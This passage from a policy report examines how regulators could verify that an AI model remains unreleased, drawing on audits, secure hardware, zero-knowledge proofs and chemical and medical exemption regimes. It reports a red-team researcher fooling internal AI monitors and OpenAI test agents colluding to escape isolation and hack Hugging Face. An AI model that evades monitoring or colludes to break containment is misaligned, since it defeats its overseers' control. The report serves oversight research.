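These arrangements show that developers will open their files to outsiders they trust. But none was designed to establish whether a model had been released, and a regulator could not rely on the same terms. If a developer can veto the report, nobody can tell whether it went unpublished because the auditor found a release. A workable contract would let the developer redact the auditor's reasons but not its conclusion about whether the model was released, and would let the auditor say publicly if it could not reach a conclusion.

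It would also specify more than one source of evidence. For an earlier review of Anthropic, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Existing documents are the most valuable of these in an exemption case, because the developer wrote them before it knew an auditor would read them.

### Secure hardware that runs an agreed check

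A computer can do part of the auditor's job. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The regulator and the developer first agree on a short program that compares the access log with the staff list and outputs one word. The processor loads the program, calculates its hash and signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. Both sides check the signature to confirm that the agreed program is running. The developer then sends its encrypted records to the program, which releases only the result.

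The same method could remove the need to trust someone to calculate the hash of the weights when a checkpoint is registered. The protected program could read the weights file piece by piece, output the hash and keep nothing. Reading a 2-terabyte file at 1 gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes.

Secure hardware is fast. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which two older image-recognition models took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long to run inside a protected area as outside it. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A flaw in the chip's internal software could expose the records and let the developer fake the result. So could a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The risk is greater if the machine is in the developer's building, where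 its engineers can work on it undisturbed. Officials could reduce the risk by bringing their own machine, as long as the developer could inspect it too.

### A zero-knowledge proof about access

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either an auditor with the records or a manufacturer with the chip. The developer proves by mathematics that a statement about its records is true, and the regulator learns nothing else from the proof. Take the statement "no account outside this committed staff list was granted access to the model with this hash". The proof has five steps:

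1. The developer commits to its records. It adds random digits to the staff list and the access log, hashes each of them, and gives the regulator the two hashes. It can no longer change either file without the regulator noticing, and the random digits stop anyone from guessing the contents and testing the guess.
2. The two sides write the rule as a program. For every line of the log that contains the model's hash, the program checks that the account is on the staff list. It also recalculates the hashes of both files, so the developer can't leave out an inconvenient line.
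3. Software turns the program into additions and multiplications, and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
4. The developer runs the calculation on its real files and produces a proof, which may be only a few dozen kilobytes long.
5. The regulator checks the proof with the second key, the hashes of the two files and the model's hash. It never receives the list or the log.

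Any program can be written as arithmetic, and this one is fairly easy. Suppose that the staff accounts are numbers 3, 7 and 12. Account *a* is on the list exactly when

(*a* − 3)(*a* − 7)(*a* − 12) = 0

For account 7, the middle bracket is zero, so the product is zero. For account 9, the product is 6 × 2 × (−3) = −36, so the check fails. Practical systems use faster ways to test whether a number is in a long table.

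In Scaramuzza and colleagues' notation, the developer shows that it knows a secret *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. *C* is the program, *x* is the three public hashes, *w* is the two files with their random digits, and *y* is the result "true".

The regulator can check the calculation without repeating it because the software encodes all the steps in a polynomial, an expression such as *x*³ + 2*x* + 5. If every step is correct, the polynomial satisfies a certain equation at every point. An error makes the two sides of the equation different polynomials, which can agree at no more than *d* points if their degree is *d*. A common system has about 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, so with a degree of 1 million, a check at one random point has about a 10⁻⁷⁰ chance of missing an error. The developer must commit to the polynomial before learning which point the regulator will check, and random numbers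 mixed into the polynomial stop the check from revealing anything about the files.

Scaramuzza and colleagues built a system called ZKMLOps to make such proofs part of a company's routine. A coordinating program takes each audit through setup, key exchange, proof and verification, and checks at every stage that the right files are in place. The company can replace one proof method with another without rebuilding the rest of the system. Before an audit, the company's engineers record its purpose, the chosen proof method and that method's weaknesses. In the main example, a bank proves that a credit score came from its approved model without revealing the model.

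The researchers ran their tests on a desktop computer. Proving that a model with 110 weights had produced a particular answer took 0.4 or 0.6 seconds, depending on the method. For a model with 7,800 weights, it took 0.7 seconds. Checking these proofs took about 0.15 to 0.33 seconds, and the proof files were 21 to 33 kilobytes. For five image models with between 415,000 and 3.5 million weights, each proof took about 7.8 seconds, although the researchers timed each one only once. The times hardly varied because the software had padded all five calculations to the same length.

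Those times are short because the models are tiny. For the two smallest, making a proof took roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. A model with a trillion weights is nearly 300,000 times as large as the largest one tested, so proofs about a frontier model's computations remain far more demanding than those in these experiments.

A proof about access avoids that problem, because nobody has to run the model. The computation required depends on the length of the log and the staff list. Scaramuzza and colleagues did not test a proof of this kind, but it uses standard techniques, and a log of 10,000 grants is small. Most of the expense would probably be specialists' time to write the program and connect it to the company's records.

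### What the proof leaves out

The proof relies on two files, the log and the staff list, and the developer wrote both. If an engineer gave a partner the password to a staff account, the log would record the partner's use under that account. If the developer added the partner's employees to the staff list before committing to it, the proven statement would be true but worthless as evidence. An auditor could compare the list with payroll or tax records, but would need access to them.

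Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a related weakness, which they call the deployment integrity gap. A company can commit to one model, prove things about it for years, and run a different one for its customers. They suggest closing the gap with secure hardware that confirms what is running, signed records of every model a server loads, or a linked chain of hashes covering every question and answer.

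Logs may be incomplete even if nobody has falsified them. METR's researcher inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI agent, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. But an employee who wanted to hide a partner's access might not leave such notes on a company computer.

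The proof also applies only to the model with the stated hash. A converted copy has a different hash, and a copy on someone else's hard drive doesn't appear in any log, so no calculation on the developer's files can rule out such copies. The method can't settle legal questions either, since no one can write a program that decides whether a system's sole purpose is science.

### Guarantees built into chips

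If chips recorded their own work, the developer would no longer be the only source of the evidence. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. The guarantee processor can use a secret key to sign statements about what the chip has done. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the key, and the guarantee processor can no longer sign anything.

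Guarantee processors in different machines could also combine their records. In one of Petrie and colleagues' examples, the processors jointly confirm that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. To support a research exemption, they might confirm that every chip running a certain checkpoint had sent its output only to addresses inside the company. The records could not show who received the output at those addresses, or whether an employee passed it on.

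The greatest advantage of guarantee processors is that they come closer than any other method to showing that no usable copy of a model exists outside the company. The processor could encrypt the weights so that only particular approved devices can decrypt them. If a developer trained a model entirely on chips with these processors, a stolen or secretly shared file would be useless on other devices. This works only for models that have never been on ordinary chips.

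In April 2025 this design was still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they could apply. The design has to withstand attacks by governments, and everyone relying on it has to trust the supply chain. Ordinary secure hardware for AI chips was further along, but did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, which include training any large model. Baker and colleagues reached a similar judgement in July 2025. They described devices that could be attached to existing chips to monitor the data passing between them, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. They thought a determined developer could probably get round both built-in and attached devices until researchers made substantial progress. They considered whistleblower programmes the closest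 to ready.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about leaks. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe called the access in the Commission's draft rules "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". The draft covered source code, weights, infrastructure and every level of employee access, and CCIA Europe noted that even this list seemed incomplete. The Commission kept the weights and employee-level access in the final version.

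Such access would usually be a disproportionate response to an exemption claim, and Article 78 should prevent the Commission from demanding weights merely to learn who has an account. Confidentiality practices like METR's partly address the fear of leaks. METR restricts logins to approved devices, has its security tested at least once a year, and logs slips and near misses. Keeping this log is a sign of good management, but it also shows that slips happen.

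The security objection is stronger. A regulator that stores a frontier model's weights becomes a target for the same spies and criminals who want to steal from the developer, and it may have a much smaller security budget. The Commission can also have a developer stop logging its evaluators' activity, so that the developer can't watch the tests and prepare for them, but the developer might then not notice someone misusing an evaluator's account. In an exemption case, the weights can stay on the developer's systems, and the developer could safely record everything the auditor does because the auditor has no tests to hide.

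Cost is harder to assess, because there is no public example of an audit like this. METR's review of the automated-research section, just one part of one report, took from 6 March to 27 April. A large developer can afford several such reviews a year, but a start-up with ten employees might find even one a serious distraction. Gauci suggests funding secure inspection facilities through an industry levy, as financial regulators do. Regulators could also reduce the burden by reserving full audits for large models with many users and accepting redacted records from everyone else unless something looks wrong.

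| Method | What it reveals, and to whom | What it can establish | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted records | Dates, employers and coded names, to the regulator | That the visible entries show no outsider | Yes |
| Inspection at the developer's premises | Whatever the inspectors read, but they take little away | That the records match the working systems on the day | Yes |
| Independent auditor who reports the answer | Everything relevant to the auditor; one answer to the regulator | That a trusted person found no release in the records | Yes, if the developer has no veto |
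| Secure hardware running an agreed check | One result | That the agreed program gave this result for the records supplied | Yes for small checks, if both sides trust the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That one statement is true | That the committed log and staff list satisfy the rule | Possible for access lists, but untested; not practical for frontier models' computations |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Signed summaries of what the chips did | Which checkpoints ran, where output went, and that copies won't run elsewhere | No; still a proposal in 2025 |

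## How do chemical, medical and weapons rules police their research exemptions?

Unlike the AI Act, EU chemicals law requires companies to file a notice before using a research exemption for larger projects. American rules on medical tests require no notice, but the regulator can disregard a research label if the company sells the product for a non-research use. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the weight of chemicals that can be used for research. All three systems are more than a decade old, so some of their weaknesses are known.

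### Notifying chemical research in the EU

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data. REACH defines scientific research as work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, so it needs no registration. The limit applies to the whole company, so a firm can't avoid it by splitting the work among laboratories.

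Research aimed at a new product or production process, which REACH calls product and process orientated research and development (PPORD), may use more of a substance. It is exempt from registration for five years if the company notifies ECHA. ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017) lists what the company must file: its own identity, the substance and its hazard classification, the quantity it expects to make or import that year, and the names and addresses of any customers taking part. The company also pays a fee, and can normally start after ECHA has had two weeks to check that the notice is complete. ECHA forwards the details to the national authorities concerned, and both ECHA and the authorities must keep them confidential.

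Only staff of the company and its listed customers may handle the substance, and it must never reach the general public, inside or outside the EU. A listed customer that wants to use it for anything except the research must wait until the supplier registers it for that use. When the exemption ends, the company must register the substance or collect what is left for disposal.

ECHA expects the company to track every quantity through shipping papers, disposal records and figures for losses during processing. A company can therefore separate its research output from the rest. If it makes 11 tonnes a year and uses 2 for research, it notifies ECHA of the 2 tonnes and registers the other 9.

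ECHA can add conditions at any time during the exemption. It can require regular reports on the quantities made, used and lost, proof that the company can trace them, and confirmation from every customer that it follows worker-protection and environmental law. If the agency identifies a risk, it can also limit the quantities, the activities or the duration. It has no inspectors of its own for this, so if a company misses a deadline to provide information, ECHA asks the national enforcement authorities to act.

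A company that needs longer than five years must show what it has achieved so far and submit a research programme with objectives, tasks, methods and a timetable. ECHA can then extend the exemption by up to five years, or up to ten if the substance is only for developing medicines or is never placed on the market. ECHA counts any supply to a listed customer as placing on the market, so the longer extension is mostly for medicines and in-house work.

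Most notices get little scrutiny. According to ECHA's *PPORD assessment process* (2022), a coordinator screens every notice, but experts assess only extension requests and notices the coordinator considers "of concern", and the rest close automatically. In an expert assessment, one specialist checks the substance's identity and classification, the quantities and the number of recipients. A second specialist verifies the conclusions.

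There is little public evidence on how many companies abuse the research exemption. For ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020), national inspectors checked 1,420 substances at 813 companies in 28 countries. Companies broke at least one of the rules under review for 180 (15%) of the 1,193 substances that needed registration, and 77 substances had no registration. The inspectors did not measure compliance with the research exemption, which the report mentions only as one of several "other reasons" why 57 substances needed no registration.

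The same inspections covered a similar arrangement for intermediates, substances that a factory makes only to turn into other substances. Intermediates qualify for simpler registration if the company keeps them under strict control. In 226 checks, inspectors found 32 substances that did not qualify and 44 that the company was not keeping under the required conditions. The inspectors did not choose a representative sample, and research projects may be better run than factories. Even so, the results suggest that enforcing a rule based on containment requires site inspections. The inspectors also found that 408 of the companies had no system for tracking their yearly volumes.

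ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016) says that the research exemption is well used by large companies and allows large-scale research without a heavy administrative burden. ECHA is assessing its own scheme, but companies would be unlikely to use the exemption so much if the paperwork were worse than registration. The report also covers the lower registration fees that small companies pay. When ECHA checked 1,770 companies' claims about their size, 58% were wrong, which it blamed on a complicated definition that depends on who owns the company. The companies it checked may not have been typical, but the error rate is relevant to the AI Act, whose research exemptions also depend on self-assessment and are at least as hard to interpret.

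### "Research use only" tests in the United States

In the United States, a company selling a diagnostic test must normally meet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) requirements for medical devices, which may include clearance or approval before sale. A product still in the laboratory research phase is exempt from most of these requirements, but the manufacturer must label it "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The exemption has no quantity limit or expiry date, and the manufacturer does not have to notify the FDA.

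The FDA looks beyond such a label to the manufacturer's objective intent. Otherwise, a company could print the label on a finished cancer test and sell the test to hospitals that would ignore the warning. Under the federal rule on intended use, evidence of intent can include the manufacturer's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the manufacturer distributes it.

The FDA's 2013 guidance gives examples of conduct that conflicts with the label, such as advertising how accurately a product diagnoses a disease, explaining how to interpret a patient's result, or seeking business from clinical laboratories that do no research. Technical support can also conflict with the label, for instance if the manufacturer's specialists help a hospital laboratory validate the product for use on patients. The FDA weighs all the circumstances, so a single sale to a hospital does not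 necessarily decide the case.

In June 2010, the FDA applied this approach to Illumina, a company that makes equipment for reading DNA. Illumina had labelled one of its genetic testing chips for research use only, but was supplying it to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics, which sold genetic tests to the public. The FDA wrote to Illumina that the company was knowingly providing the chip for a use the agency had neither cleared nor approved. The agency relied on what Illumina knew about its customers' businesses, and did not need to find a false statement on the label or a patient who had bought the chip from Illumina.

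How much a manufacturer's knowledge should count remained controversial. In a 2011 draft of the guidance, the FDA advised manufacturers to stop selling a research product to a laboratory if they learned it was using the product for diagnosis. The agency dropped that advice from the final version after manufacturers and laboratories objected, partly because many clinical laboratories also do research. A manufacturer that sells without advertising or offering clinical support is therefore harder to pursue than one that advertises.

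A clinical laboratory can also buy research products and use them to build its own test. The FDA tried to regulate such tests as medical devices, but a federal court in Texas struck down its rule in March 2025. The agency can still act against a manufacturer that promotes a research product for diagnosis, but it has much less control over the laboratory that uses it. AI regulation would have a similar gap if a regulator could pursue the developer of a "research" model but not the bank that used it on real customers. The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it also regulates deployers.

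### Research limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows research on the substances in them. Its strictest rules cover the chemicals in Schedule 1, a list that includes the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may make or use these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for those purposes at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

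Within that national limit, the rules depend on the quantity and purpose:

| Place of production | Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Declaration and routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Less than 100 grams a year | No |
| A government-approved facility for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | 10 kilograms a year | Yes |
| One government-approved facility for protective purposes | 10 kilograms a year | Yes |
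| The country's single small-scale facility | Within the national limit of 1 tonne | Yes |

The 100-gram allowance does not cover research for protective purposes, presumably because work on defences against nerve agents most resembles work on the weapons themselves. The convention also restricts equipment, which inspectors can check without having to judge what the scientists intend to do with it. At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously.

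A country must declare a new facility above the laboratory threshold at least 180 days before the facility starts work. Each year, the country reports what the facility made and used in the previous year and what it expects to do in the next. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, can compare both reports with the site's stocks and records. At facilities other than the country's single small-scale facility, they check that staff are making only the declared chemicals, that the quantities suit the declared purpose, and that nobody has diverted any for another use.

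The 100-gram threshold is a compromise between safety and convenience. It spares many university and hospital laboratories from inspection, but 100 grams of VX in theory contains thousands of lethal doses, so a laboratory could stay below the limit and still hold enough for an attack. The convention's drafters were mainly concerned with armies, which need far more than that to fight a war.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's research limits and declaration rules for Schedule 1 apply only to chemicals on that list. The Novichok nerve agent used in a 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not listed. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical made for that purpose. The treaty's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, and the change took effect in 2020.

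Routine inspections also depend on honest declarations, because inspectors visit the sites that a country has declared. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, OPCW inspectors found traces of sarin and VX at a military research site where the government had not declared either agent. The inspectors could detect them because chemicals leave residues that survive cleaning.

### Managed access during challenge inspections

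Under the convention, a member country that suspects a violation can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member country, declared or not. This "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected country cannot refuse, but it can negotiate how much the inspectors see in order to protect military or commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The rules for this are known as managed access.

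The country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It can limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the result does not reveal a company's own formula. It can also offer random selective access, letting the inspectors choose a given number or percentage of rooms to enter. A country that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way, perhaps by opening a pipe if it won't let them read the control screen.

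That last duty would transfer well to AI. A developer that refused to show its training code would have to produce access records or accept an auditor instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that an international AI agreement go further by defining a refusal to cooperate as a procedural breach and presuming that it hides a more serious violation, as nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can. This presumption would be harsh on a company with a good reason for secrecy, so it should probably apply only after the company has rejected every alternative.

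Some of the other rules would make an AI inspection ineffective. Computers are usually incidental at a chemical plant, but they hold most of the evidence in an AI exemption case, so an inspector who sees only blank screens will learn very little.

The timetable would not work for AI either. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border and can take up to another 108 hours to let the team into the site. During that time, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, which makes it harder to remove tonnes of equipment. But an AI developer could revoke a partner's account in seconds and send a model out over a network. An AI inspection with that much delay would need records that the developer could no longer change, such as logs whose cryptographic hashes it had already filed with an auditor.

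Challenge inspections are a strong power, but no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A request is a public accusation against another government, and a mistaken one could be embarrassing. The threat of an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody has shown how well managed access works in a real challenge inspection.

### Which features would work for AI?

The AI Act's exemption for research before release requires less paperwork than any of these systems except the American one, which at least requires a label.

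| Exemption | Ceiling | Filing before relying on it | Expiry | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, product research | No more than the research needs | Notice with quantity and customers | Five years, unless extended | Shipping, use and disposal records |
| American research-only tests | None | None | None | Marketing, distribution and support |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | By weight | Declaration, unless a laboratory makes less than 100 grams | None | Stocks, records and samples |
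| AI Act, Article 2(8) | None | None | On release | Whatever records the developer kept |

Prior notice would be the easiest feature to copy. A developer could name the pre-training run, estimate the computing it will take, state roughly how many staff will use the model, and list every outsider with access. Under REACH, a notifier has to allow for foreseeable variations in a substance's composition and needs a new notice only if the substance's identity changes. An AI notice could handle changing versions similarly, by covering every checkpoint from one pre-training run.

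The list of outsiders would be more useful than the rest of the notice. At present, an authority that finds an outside user may have to argue over whether the developer supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity. With a REACH-style list, it would only have to show that someone with access was not listed. A dishonest developer could leave a partner off or file nothing, but either would itself be a breach, and easier to prove than the developer's purpose.

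The notice alone would not verify much, as ECHA's automatic closures show, but it would give the regulator a dated statement to test and a reason to ask questions when a whistleblower contradicts it. Developers might object that a list of unreleased models is very sensitive, and a leak from it could do more damage than a leak about a single company. But ECHA also holds confidential information about companies' unfinished products, and the notice would not need to include weights or code. The duty could begin only above a certain size of training run, so that doctoral students would not have to file.

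A time limit would also help, though five years is far too long for AI. A developer could train a model, use it across the company, replace it and retire it well before the first renewal. Six months would be more realistic. At renewal, the developer would have to explain what research it had done with the model and what remained, as a chemical company does now. A team studying how a model computes its answers should find that easy, but a company whose engineers had only been using the model to write code would have to renew on false grounds, comply with the ordinary rules or stop that use.

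A developer might try to restart an exemption's time limit by training a nearly identical model. Chemists can change a molecule too, but they then have to show that the new one works, whereas a developer can often expect a similar training run to produce a similar model. Regulators should therefore use the renewal form to ask about earlier models that did the same job.

The FDA's approach to labels needs the least adaptation, because AI companies already release products as "research previews". An authority could ask whether the developer's sales staff approached the customer, whether its engineers connected the model to the customer's live systems, and whether the contract promised a level of service. If a developer gave a research-only model to a company it knew was selling access to the public, Illumina's case would be a good guide, and the developer could not rely on the words "research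 only" in the licence.

Conduct is harder to judge when a model stays inside the company, because there are no advertisements or customers, but internal practices can provide similar evidence. If an engineer has to be on call overnight in case the model stops working, or managers plan product deadlines around its output, other teams probably depend on it as a tool. These facts would not settle whether in-house use ends the exemption, but they would help to show that the use was no longer an experiment.

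### Copies that leave no gap

Chemical inspectors can check a laboratory's records against its remaining stock, but model weights allow no equivalent check. If a laboratory made 80 grams of a substance, used 50 and destroyed 10, it should have 20 left. If only 5 remain, the laboratory has to explain the missing 15. Copying a model leaves no such gap, and whoever receives the copy can make a thousand more at almost no cost.

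REACH's rule on leftovers is nearly useless for AI. A chemical company can collect drums from its customers and weigh them, but a developer that asks a partner to delete its files and send a certificate has no similar way to check whether the partner kept a copy. For the same reason, a time limit on AI research works better if outsiders use the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can switch off their access.

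A deleted model also leaves no physical residue like the traces of nerve agent in Syria. Logs, backups and invoices may survive, and forensic specialists can sometimes recover deleted files, but this depends on how someone set up the computers. A careful operator can encrypt a disk and destroy the key. An inspector who arrives late may therefore find nothing, so the rules have to make developers keep records from the start.

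### Could computing power replace weight?

Weight limits work for nerve agents because weight is related to both danger and purpose. An army needs tonnes of an agent, far more than the grams a researcher needs to study an antidote. AI has no accepted quantity that separates research from use.

Computing power is the obvious quantity to limit in AI research. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run takes, the AI Act already uses that number to identify the most capable models, and chips are large and expensive enough for an inspector to count. A limit on the number of chips in a research facility would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on the size of reaction vessels. Inspectors could then use compute accounting to check whether the operator had declared all the work.

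A ceiling on computing power is hard to set because the biggest experiments use much more than a small release. Serving the hypothetical partner's 1,000 heavy users in the compute-accounting example would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations a year. Training a single model at 10²³ operations, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, takes nearly 14 times as much. A ceiling low enough to catch that partner's use would prohibit a fairly modest research project, while one high enough to allow frontier research would permit releases many times larger.

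A limit on training also does not restrict how the model is used afterwards. Each experiment on a nerve agent uses some of it up, so 100 grams is enough for only a limited number of experiments or attacks. Using a model does not use it up, so after training, the developer can serve one researcher or a million customers with the same weights.

A fixed ceiling would also become less accurate over time. A gram of VX is as dangerous now as it was in 1997, but better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations. The regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and a laboratory that complied one year might break the rule the next with an identical project. Baker and colleagues write that any technical limit must also be shown to reduce the risk it was meant to address, even if inspectors can verify beyond doubt that a model took fewer than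 a certain number of operations to train.

The number of people with access is a better measure of use. A research exemption might allow 50 named users, similar to REACH's list of customers. But one user could run thousands of AI agents or pass answers to other people, so the regulator would also need to limit each account's output. These limits would still be somewhat arbitrary, like the 100-gram threshold.

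Computing power would be more useful for deciding who has to file a notice than for deciding what counts as research. If the threshold for notices were slightly wrong, a few harmless projects would have to fill in a form, or a few important ones would not. That is a much smaller mistake than treating a large experiment as a product, or a small commercial release as research.

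## Would a rule that does not depend on release be easier to enforce?

A regulator would not have to prove a release if a developer's duties began with something easier to observe, such as a very large training run or the first day staff use a model. California has had such a law since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed one that starts the same year. In November 2026, several writers proposed going further by restricting what developers may do with unreleased models.

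### The case for covering unreleased models

Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Legislators exempted research partly because they expected a model in a laboratory to expose few people to harm. But an internal model can be more dangerous than a public one if it is more capable and has fewer restrictions. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say this is common, and that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

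The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face happened during a test of this kind. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and then broke in. OpenAI had a good reason to switch the safeguards off, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. A law on internal models therefore can't simply require the same safeguards that public models have.

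### California's Senate Bill 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no research exemption. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, so the law covers a company once it starts a run it intends to take past the threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

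Large frontier developers have four duties that concern unreleased models:

- **Decisions.** They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they review risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- **Internal use.** The framework must cover "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
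- **Security.** It must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering.
- **Reports to the state.** Every three months, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing.

A developer must follow its framework as well as publish it. A false statement about compliance is a separate violation unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

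Release still matters for some purposes. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but a company that never deploys a model does not have to publish one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so access for government testers and contracted evaluators is not deployment. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention leave that question open.

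The law is also much narrower than the AI Act. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. An in-house recruitment tool that discriminated against applicants would fall outside the law, regardless of how much computing power its training used.

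The reporting duty has gaps too. "Internal use" and "extensively" are undefined, so a company could argue that the Hugging Face agents were under evaluation rather than in use. The intrusion also might not have been a reportable "critical safety incident", because most kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining kind requires a model to deceive its developer to defeat monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

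Quarterly reports may also arrive late. METR put the average lead of internal models over public ones at about two months, so staff could start using a model in early January and customers in early March, before the developer's first report of the year. The report also summarises risk assessments and need not list models, users or the date staff first had access.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum with her first signature, Hochul complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

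The amendment replaced much of the text with California's. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' safety frameworks as identical, so New York's must cover internal use as well. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use.

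New York differs from California mainly in enforcement. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with the state by 1 January 2027, through a portal that opened on 10 November. The state will then know which companies to watch, but it will learn less from their names than the EU's chemicals agency learns from project notices. The office in charge, part of the state's financial regulator, can write rules to implement the law, so it could perhaps ask for more information.

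Illinois's law, Senate Bill 315, has the same general form. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the three states' laws together as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Laws with shared origins can still impose different duties, as New York's shorter deadline shows, so a developer can't assume that its California paperwork will meet Illinois's requirements.

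None of the three states has much of an enforcement record yet. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the New York office's first full-time appointment in September. The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

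California's law is the oldest, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still treats basic questions about it as open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report describes the law as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It also calls for California to build its capacity to evaluate models. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the report reflects close knowledge of both sides but is not fully independent of them.

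Senate Bill 53 itself provides little means of verification. It does not give the state a right to enter premises, test a model or copy access logs, and only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A misleading answer that might bring a company a fine of hundreds of millions of euros under the AI Act carries a penalty of at most $1 million per violation in California.

### Checking computing power instead of release

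To decide whether one of these laws covers a company, an authority has to verify how much computing a training run used and how much revenue the company earned. Both are easier to verify than the fact that a model has not been released. Revenue appears in audited accounts, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs a great many chips.

The chips in the earlier compute-accounting example each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A facility with 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and one with 100,000 would take about 29. Either run would use about 69 million chip-hours and, at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, cost about $140 million. The cloud provider or electricity company would also have its own records of the work. Hiding the run in the 2% of the smaller facility's work that auditors couldn't explain would take almost 40 years.

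An authority also needs to show only once that a training run passed 10²⁶ operations, because the developer can't undo that, whereas a claim that a model is unreleased may become false the next day. Estimates of the computation used can be wrong by several percent, but this matters only for runs close to the threshold.

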